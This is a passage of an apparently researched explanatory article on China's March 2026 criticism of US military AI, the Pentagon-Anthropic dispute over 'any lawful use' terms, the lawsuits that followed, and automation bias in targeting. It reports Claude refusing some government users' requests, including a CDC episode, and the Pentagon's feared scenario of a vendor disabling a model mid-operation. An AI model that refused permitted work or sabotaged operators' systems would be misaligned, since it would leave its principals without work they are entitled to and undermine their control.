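# China's March 2026 warning about US military use of AI

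## What the Chinese defence ministry said on 11 March 2026

On 11 March 2026, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of National Defense, criticised the US military's use of artificial intelligence. A reporter had asked him about reports that the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about the AI tools that US forces had used against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that giving AI too much influence over war decisions, or letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies, erodes ethical restraint and accountability in war and could lead to a loss of control over the technology. He compared that outcome to the American film *The Terminator*. He said that people must stay in charge of military AI and that China would work with other countries on AI governance through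 the United Nations.

Jiang had been in the job for about ten months. *New spokesman vows prompt release of defense-related info*, by the China Daily reporter Jiang Chenglong (2025), reported his debut in May 2025. The spokesman is also deputy head of the ministry's information office. He trained at the foreign-languages university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, and has held posts including director of the translation department in the ministry's office for international military cooperation.

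China's Ministry of National Defense published the exchange in Chinese and English as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*. The Chinese introduction describes Jiang as "releasing information" on recent military matters and doesn't mention a press conference. Neither the reporter who asked the question nor the outlet is named. The ministry had used the same layout before, as in *The Japanese Side Should Act Prudently on Military and Security Matters* (2025), and China Daily described a similar release in May 2026 as an "online news briefing". The exchange was therefore probably a prepared text, which makes its wording worth reading closely.

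### The question and the events behind it

The reports about the Pentagon's demand concerned above all Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Claude is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are others. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted those limits gone. The quarrel and two military operations ran side by side in the ten weeks before Jiang spoke:

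- January 2026: US forces capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. Reuters dates the standoff between the Pentagon and Anthropic from the same month.
- 16 February: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is close to declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Anyone who wants to do business with the US military would then have to cut ties with the company.
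- 24 February: Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to grant what Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) called "unfettered access".
- 26 and 27 February: Anthropic refuses. President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth imposes the supply-chain label, as Tech Policy Press' *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* sets out.
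- 28 February: the war with Iran begins.
- 2 March: China's foreign ministry objects to a reported Pentagon plan to search Chinese networks for weaknesses with AI.
- 4 March: the Washington Post reports that US forces are using Claude in the war.
- 9 March: Anthropic sues the federal government.
- 11 March: Jiang answers his question. On the same date Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, releases a video in which he praises the AI tools in use against Iran and says, in remarks that DefenseScoop reported, that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

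The question put to Jiang presented it as fact that AI was used "extensively" in both operations, but the evidence was much stronger for Iran than for Venezuela. US Central Command had confirmed that its forces were using a range of AI tools to manage data for the Iran operations, as Bloomberg reported on 5 March in *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The public evidence for Venezuela was press reporting, chiefly by the Wall Street Journal. The German broadcaster DW noted that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would comment on it and that outsiders did not know what Claude had done in the raid. The public record does not establish that AI was used extensively in Venezuela.

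### The answer, part by part

Jiang's reply is about 170 words long in English and three long sentences in Chinese. It contains four objections, two feared results, one principle, one accusation and one proposal. The table shows the ministry's English version beside a closer translation of the Chinese.

| Part | The ministry's English | The Chinese, rendered closely |
|---|---|---|
| Objection: no limits | "the unrestricted application of AI by the military" | pushing ahead with the militarisation of AI without limits |
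| Objection: sovereignty | "using AI as a tool to violate the sovereignty of other nations" | the same |
| Objection: decisions | "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" | the same |
| Objection: killing | "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" | letting algorithms hold the power of life and death over people |
| Feared result: ethics | "erode ethical restraints and accountability in wars" | erode the restraints that ethics and responsibility place on war |
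| Feared result: control | "risk technological runaway"; the *Terminator* dystopia "could one day come true" | may lead to loss of control over technology (技术失控), and even make the disaster scenes of *The Terminator* real |
| Principle | "human primacy must be upheld"; weapon systems "must be put under human control" | military AI should keep to being led by people (由人主导); nothing on weapon systems |
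| Accusation | using a lead in AI to "pursue absolute military dominance" | using an advantage in AI to seek absolute military hegemony (绝对军事霸权) |
| Proposal | "multilateral AI governance with UN centrality" | the same |

Jiang's sovereignty objection is about what the United States does with its forces and has little to do with AI as such. Whether a raid on a foreign capital violates sovereignty does not depend on the software that helped to plan it. He also does not oppose military AI in general, since "without limits" and "excessively" both leave room for a good deal of it. He did not say how much influence over a war decision would be too much.

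His objections about decisions and about killing apply to different kinds of system. A decision-support system gathers and ranks information or recommends a course of action, for example by proposing targets, but leaves the decision to a person, which is how the Pentagon described its AI tools in Iran. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. American commanders rely heavily on this distinction. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, they distinguish AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it. Jiang's phrase about algorithms with power over life and death most naturally describes autonomous weapons, but it could also cover a recommendation that an officer approves without reviewing it.

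Two recurring expressions in this debate describe a person's role in an attack. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human "on the loop", the system can select and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can step in to stop it. Officials often use "in the loop" more loosely. When Admiral Cooper told reporters in April that humans "are always in the loop", as quoted in New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026), he was talking about tools that sift information, and the phrase does not indicate how long anyone spends checking their output. American and Chinese experts who have met unofficially since 2019 found they needed parallel lists of definitions, which they published as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and were still adding to in January 2026.

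In both languages, Jiang said without qualification that the practices he listed erode ethics and accountability. He said only that loss of control may follow, with *The Terminator* as the extreme case.

Jiang's answer did not name the United States as the offender. The question named the country, but the reply mentioned it only in describing a film as American. Chinese spokespeople often leave the target of a criticism unnamed, and the question made the target clear. Leaving it unnamed allows the ministry to present its objections as rules for everybody, which also makes it fair to hold the PLA to them.

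### A clause that is only in the English

The two versions differ most in the row on principle. The English version states that China believes all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, while the Chinese answer has only the broader idea that people should lead the military use of AI.

The bilingual text circulated as a repost on a Tencent news page, which credits the ministry's official WeChat account. A repost can lose a clause, and checking the ministry's own posting would settle the point. MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) gives some independent support for the shorter Chinese wording. The regulatory news service published this summary at 04:08 GMT, just after noon in Beijing, to introduce excerpts in Chinese. Its body refers to military AI "being human-led" and does not mention weapon systems. The summary may also have left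 something out, so it does not prove that the shorter wording is complete.

If the Chinese wording is right, it is the weaker commitment. A commander who sets the objective and lets software choose the targets could claim to be leading, but would find it harder to claim control of each weapon, though governments also disagree about what control requires.

China does not appear to have withdrawn the clause. It is in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes in English and which adds that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. It is also in both the Chinese and English texts of a submission China made to the UN in 2025, so the commitment was already available to Chinese readers before March 2026.

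More likely, a translator who knew the standard position added the familiar line, or an editor trimmed the Chinese after the translation was finished. Jiang's background in translation makes carelessness a little less likely, but there is no evidence that he wrote the English himself. The mismatch shows only that the ministry gave foreign readers a firmer sentence about weapons that day than it gave Chinese readers. Older texts that include the line in both languages are better sources for a Chinese commitment to human control of weapons.

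Some smaller changes in the English version go the other way. "Militarisation" became "application", and "hegemony", a standard pejorative for American power in Chinese official language, became "dominance". In Chinese, Jiang said that China has always held to its principles on military AI. The English omits "always", and so drops a claim about China's record. The Chinese version of the question also uses the American department's old name, the defence department, while the English uses the Department of War.

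### Stock phrases and new ones

Much of the second half of the answer repeated what the ministry had said before. At a regular press conference on 30 November 2023, Jiang's predecessor Wu Qian was asked about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI. His reply is in China's Ministry of National Defense's *共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023) (roughly, "jointly regulating the development of military AI"). Wu cited the same two principles as Jiang, putting people at the centre and using AI for good. He also opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. The Chinese text of his reply ends by saying that China wanted to ensure that the weapon systems concerned would *always* remain under human control, the clause missing from the Chinese text of 2026.

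Wu's answer also shows that the ministry's English translations can be loose. The translation omits both "territorial security" and "always". A second copy, dated the next morning and also credited to the ministry's website, has a different translation of the same Chinese, so the ministry evidently did not treat its English as fixed. This makes one extra clause in 2026 look less remarkable.

Other phrases in Jiang's answer also echo earlier Chinese statements. In the English version of the 2025 UN submission, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. The Chinese original, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, uses the neutral word for advantage (优势) where Jiang said hegemony (霸权), so his version was harsher. His closing wish that AI should develop in a direction that favours human civilisation is nearly the same as one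 in that submission. The idea that people should lead had also appeared in the PLA's own newspaper. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports an article the newspaper published on 31 December 2024, which held that AI must remain a tool under human judgment and should enhance human agency, not replace it.

In the first half of his answer, Jiang departed from what Wu had said. He raised AI's excessive influence on war decisions, algorithms with power over life and death, the erosion of accountability and loss of control, and he mentioned a film. Wu had brought up none of these, speaking only of the "misuse, abuse and malicious use" of weapon systems, without examples. Jiang also left out Wu's main appeal, that all countries, especially the major ones, should be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. China Daily had used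 that phrase in its headline, *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (Jiang Chenglong, 2023). The occasions explain much of the difference. Wu spoke amid news of a possible understanding with Washington, while Jiang was answering a question about American conduct in two military operations.

Nine days before Jiang's answer, the foreign ministry had responded quite differently to a question on a related subject. Shenzhen TV asked its spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, to find flaws to exploit in a conflict. Mao called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*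 (2026). She accused it of having attacked and "pre-positioned" against Chinese infrastructure even before it used AI, meaning that it had planted access in networks for later use. She added that the US government even asks big technology companies to serve its political and military aims. The written version is dated 3 March, but she spoke on Monday 2 March, according to Xinhua's *China will ensure its cyber security with all measures necessary* (2026). Zhao's *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (2026), published in China Daily the same day, says China conveyed "solemn concerns" to Washington through several channels.

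Mao complained as an injured party, naming the United States and promising "all measures necessary" in defence, but did not state a principle about human control or propose UN rules. The question put to Mao had quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who justified the plan by a "lack of guardrails" in China. Mao did not address that claim. Both spokespeople objected to Washington enlisting its AI companies for military ends. Jiang presented the objection as an ethical issue for all armed forces, which is an easier case to make to third countries than China's worries about its own power grid.

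### How the press reported it

News agencies reported the same few sentences quite differently. *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), from China's state agency Xinhua, opens with the principle of human control and the clause about weapon systems, repeats the four objections, and ends with the UN, but leaves out *The Terminator*.

The French agency AFP did the reverse, putting the film in the headline and first sentence of its story, which a Kenyan site carried as AFP's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026). The version that ran in Pakistan, Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026), includes only the four objections and the *Terminator* line from Jiang's answer, along with a sentence on the film's plot and background on the Pentagon's row with Anthropic. It omits China's calls for human control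 of weapons and for UN rules.

Turkey's Anadolu agency came closest to reporting the full statement. Its report, published by TRT World as *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026), began with ethics and accountability, mentioned the film second, and included both the weapons clause and the proposal for UN-led governance. It cited the Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, for the claim that US forces had used AI extensively in Venezuela and Iran, although US Central Command had confirmed the use of AI in Iran six days earlier.

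The reference to *The Terminator* takes up 14 of the roughly 170 words in the English answer. In Chinese, it comes at the end of a long sentence and is introduced by "even". The English translation makes it a separate sentence, which is easier to quote in a headline. New York Magazine had already used the comparison on 2 March, in an interview about the Pentagon and Anthropic headlined *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026). The headline is as listed by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose analyst gave the interview. It is unknown whether anyone at the ministry had seen it.

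Chinese state media were also following the American dispute closely. Yang (2026), in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, a China Daily feature dated the same day as the statement, presented the dispute as evidence that militarising AI quickly is dangerous, with experts calling for clear red lines. Three weeks later, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter, compared Jiang's words with recent PLA writing that treats AI as central to future war, and judged the criticism of the United States "ultimately hypocritical". They also found that the same PLA writers insist on human control and warn against relying too much on automated decisions.

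## What the Pentagon meant by unrestricted use

Defense Secretary Hegseth himself used the word "unrestricted" in the post on X that cut Anthropic off on 27 February 2026. He wrote that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". Judge Rita Lin reproduced the post in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. Hegseth was asking for an "any lawful use" contract term, under which the vendor lets the Pentagon use its AI for every purpose the law allows and sets no further limits. Jiang criticised "the unrestricted application of AI by the military" and left out the condition that the use be lawful. Whether that was fair depends on how much the law restricts the military's use of AI.

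### The memorandum of 9 January

The demand was general policy before the public quarrel with one company. The Department of War (2026) set it out in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth issued on 9 January. He wanted an "AI-first" fighting force, and his plans went well beyond office work. One of the seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

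Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is an AI company's rules on what customers may not do with its models. He gave the official in charge of buying 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, but did not specify the wording. The order comes in a paragraph about "Responsible AI", where he also banned models with ideological "tuning" and declared that diversity policies have no place in the department. Hegseth thus treated safety limits and supposed political bias as one problem. Seven weeks later, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" for keeping two safety limits.

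Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. In AI research, alignment means how reliably a model does what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and in a memorandum about bureaucratic delay it could also mean agreement between offices. Under either meaning, he was asking commanders to accept more risk in exchange for speed, because he expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future.

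The memorandum also loosened the Pentagon's own checks while the Pentagon was asking vendors to rely on them. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress did not write. His list of "blockers" includes testing and certification. He also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the military may use it in operations, and a 30-day target leaves less time for those tests.

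### What "lawful" rules out

The law of war applies whatever software a force uses. Commanders may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack when they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to verify their targets. At home, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and statutes limit how intelligence agencies may collect Americans' communications. The Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though it does not require a person to approve each attack.

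Hegseth cannot waive a statute or the Constitution, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, so they are a much weaker guarantee. In the January memorandum, he told the Pentagon's chief AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with his new instructions, although he did not mention Directive 3000.09.

The uses permitted under an "any lawful use" clause change when the rules change. If the Pentagon relaxes a directive, more uses are permitted and the vendor has no say. A ban in the contract remains in force until both sides agree to change it. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. To the extent that it relies on policy, this argument holds only while the policy stays the same.

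Some projects that are mass surveillance in the ordinary sense of the words could still count as a lawful use. US agencies have bought commercial data about people's movements and habits without a warrant, and each purchase may be legal. Until recently, no agency had enough analysts to turn millions of these records into a picture of one person's life, but with AI the work takes far fewer. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law was not written to address.

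The Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and they often do so in secret. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude to do, so it could not challenge their judgment. In practice, "any lawful use" means any use the Pentagon considers lawful, until a court or Congress intervenes.

### The dispute with Anthropic

According to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass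 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During those years, the Pentagon had not identified the company as a supply-chain risk.

The argument began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon offers commercial AI to its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei objected to autonomous killing on practical grounds, because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be grave. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

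Neither prohibition covered decision-support systems, and Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The dispute was therefore not about the uses of AI in Iran that American commanders had described before Jiang spoke.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that would let him compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude endangers national security, while the second implies that national security depends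 on it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

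Michael afterwards argued in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

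### Two lawsuits and two results

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Both laws let the government exclude a supplier to protect its systems, but each has its own route through the courts, so Anthropic could win in one court and remain on the blacklist.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, three judges |
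| Law behind the label | A Pentagon procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Measures at issue | The label, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | The label under the 2018 act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the measures | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
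| What came next | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold until the Washington court decided | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November |

Lin's March injunction restored the position before 27 February, but it did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. In April the Washington judges left the label in place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together meant that the Pentagon could shut Anthropic out of its contracts while other agencies could go on using Claude. Defence contractors could also use Claude, but not in their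 work for the Pentagon.

At the Washington hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a government that does not trust a product can stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder steps first. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

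In August, Lin ruled mostly against the government. By then its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The government's remaining argument was that the company could not be trusted, which Lin found rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism. She held that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing, and that the label did not meet the definition in the procurement law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She rejected only some claims against individual agencies and the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

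Four weeks later, Katsas reached the opposite conclusion under the 2018 act, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On free speech, he found that Hegseth had acted because of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

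The two courts partly disagreed about which kind of limit was at issue. Lin considered the usage policy, a written promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing on military systems, while Katsas considered the model itself. Anthropic trains the model to decline some requests, so it may refuse without any action by the company. Both descriptions can be true. However, Lin examined one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security customers. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

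Legal commentators have given Anthropic some hope. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely and counted three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

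A court victory for Anthropic would not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. In September the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software through which much of the military had used Claude. Neither court has required the Pentagon to buy Anthropic's products. But the government did not break with the company entirely. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, its executives discussed collaboration with the White House, and according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use the model. Lin thought these dealings were hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

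### What the other companies accepted

The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude. It launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later contracted for OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The three companies presumably accepted terms similar to "all lawful uses", since the Pentagon made that a condition for Claude on the same platform. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns also suggests that they did. In any case, the January memorandum required the clause in every AI contract by July.

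OpenAI announced a further agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Pentagon shared OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, and that the agreement reflected both. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater".

The disagreement is over whether a contract should forbid certain uses outright or only hold the Pentagon to existing law and policy. Anthropic held out for outright prohibitions. A promise to follow existing law and policy on surveillance or autonomous weapons adds little to "any lawful use", because its limits change whenever the law or policy does, while an outright prohibition stays in place. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the Washington case,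 in a personal capacity.

Trump has since issued rules for AI vendors at presidential level as well, in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 known as NSPM-11.

Competition between vendors weakens any limit that only one of them imposes. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but did not restrict how the Pentagon could use Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok. Anthropic also lost its military business because of the refusal, and trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

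### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Elected leaders, and the commanders who answer to them, should decide how the country fights, because the public can hold them to account.
2. A company that limits what its model may do inside a military system takes a share in those decisions.
3. Law and military policy already forbid the abuses that the company fears.
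4. A vendor should therefore accept every lawful use or not sell to the military.

Anthropic never disputed the principle about elected leaders. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement starts with whether a usage limit gives a company a share in command. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, called such a limit a "private veto over lawful operations". The best evidence for his view is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer facing an incoming attack would be right to find that intolerable. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

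An "any lawful use" clause binds the company but has no direct effect on how the model behaves. A vendor can sign it and still deliver a model trained in a way that makes it refuse certain orders. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they told Lin that their concern about hidden changes to Claude would remain whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. A buyer can reduce that risk by testing the model, whichever vendor supplies it.

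If the law already forbids the feared abuses, Anthropic's prohibitions were redundant, but the Pentagon also gave up very little by accepting them, as it had done for two years. Its refusal makes more sense if it wanted to be free to change its policies later or to interpret them alone. It also had a reasonable practical motive, since a military that buys from several AI companies would rather not train its officers in each company's rules.

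Even if every step of the argument holds, it only justifies buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do. Justifying a label that damages the company's business with others requires a separate argument about sabotage or trust, and the courts have split on that question.

Anthropic made two separate arguments. The one about surveillance is that privacy law has a gap. Congress and the courts wrote the rules when the labour of analysing records itself protected people's privacy. AI removes that protection, but the rules have not changed, so Anthropic argued that a company may decline to supply the tool until Congress acts. This is a persuasive argument for legislation, but a contract with one vendor is a poor substitute, because the company can drop the prohibition whenever it likes and no citizen can enforce it.

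Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is about the reliability of its product. Language models make mistakes that are difficult to predict. The people who trained and tested Claude have seen many of them, and they judged it unfit to choose and kill targets without a person involved. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from second-guessing military expertise. Manufacturers are not normally accused of trying to make their customers' decisions when they state a product's limits. The Pentagon can reply that it also tests the models and knows far more about combat than Anthropic does. The argument also rests on what today's models can do, and they are improving quickly, so it will eventually stop applying. Under the company's terms, Anthropic itself would decide when Claude had become reliable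 enough, and critics could fairly question that arrangement.

The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should make the final decision, and Anthropic about whether Claude was ready. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns on that point understandable. Congress could satisfy both sides by setting limits in law, which would put them under democratic control and prevent the department from changing them through policy alone.

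### How far Jiang's description was accurate

Jiang was right that the Pentagon wanted vendors to impose no restrictions of their own. By the time he spoke, Hegseth had made this a condition of every future AI contract and had blacklisted the company that refused. Jiang could also have cited the January memorandum's prioritization of speed over alignment, which supports his criticism better than anything in the question he was asked.

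He was wrong if he meant that no limits remained. The law of war, the Constitution and the directive on autonomous weapons all still applied, and Anthropic had gone to court two days earlier. The English version of his answer is close to Hegseth's phrase but omits the word "lawful". The Chinese version, in which the United States pushes ahead with the militarisation of AI "without limits", goes further than the evidence supports. He could more fairly have criticised the Pentagon for asking to be the main judge of its own limits, some of which it could change by itself.

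Jiang's accusation that Washington seeks "absolute military dominance" through AI was close to Hegseth's own wording, though Jiang added "absolute". Hegseth's memorandum opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and he repeats the phrase throughout.

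## When AI influences war decisions too much

Jiang objected to AI that "excessively" affects war decisions, but all staff work affects a commander's decisions. An analyst who circles a building on a satellite photograph influences the decision to bomb it. The commander remains in control because they can look at the photograph, ask why the building matters and say no. A reasonable test of excess is whether the person deciding could reject the machine's advice in practice. That requires enough time to examine the advice, some information to compare it with, and enough independence to refuse. If any of these is missing, the machine has in effect made the decision, even though an officer signs the order.

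### How people lose the power to say no

Commanders can be poorly informed even when they have enough time to decide, although shortage of time is the more familiar worry. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In the classic case, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), a commander sees several plausible targets on the screen and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. Software can also remove alternatives before the commander sees them, so that the commander never learns there was a choice. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes commanders who now work from an algorithm's priorities instead of unfiltered data.

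Human staffs have always filtered the information commanders receive. A commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, but an AI system may not answer that question reliably.

An officer's independence from the AI depends mostly on the institution around them. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, an officer who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who follows it can argue that they used the best tool available. For that reason, an officer might approve a strike even with a full file and an hour to read it. Hegseth added to the pressure in his January memorandum by telling commanders that slowness was the greater danger.

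AI can change a military decision just by detecting something that people missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. US forces were using early software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to surveillance. The software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

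In Shabibi's account, the software only detected a vehicle, and it did so correctly. It could not establish who was inside, and a commander in the middle of a raid had little chance to find out. Without the detection, the commander would have had no decision to make. Measuring AI's influence by counting wrong recommendations would miss a case like this.

### Where AI worked in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, the software at the centre of the Iran operations, grew out of Project Maven. Google helped to build the original but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version used 179 data sources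 in 2024. Image-recognition models label objects of military interest with yellow boxes on the user's screen. The user can select an object, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. People are supposed to validate the labels during this process.

It is a decision-support system, but how much it leaves for the person giving the order to decide depends on the earlier steps. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following Shashank Joshi of The Economist, lists six steps in a planned air campaign. The table adds the damage assessment afterwards and marks the steps where AI was used.

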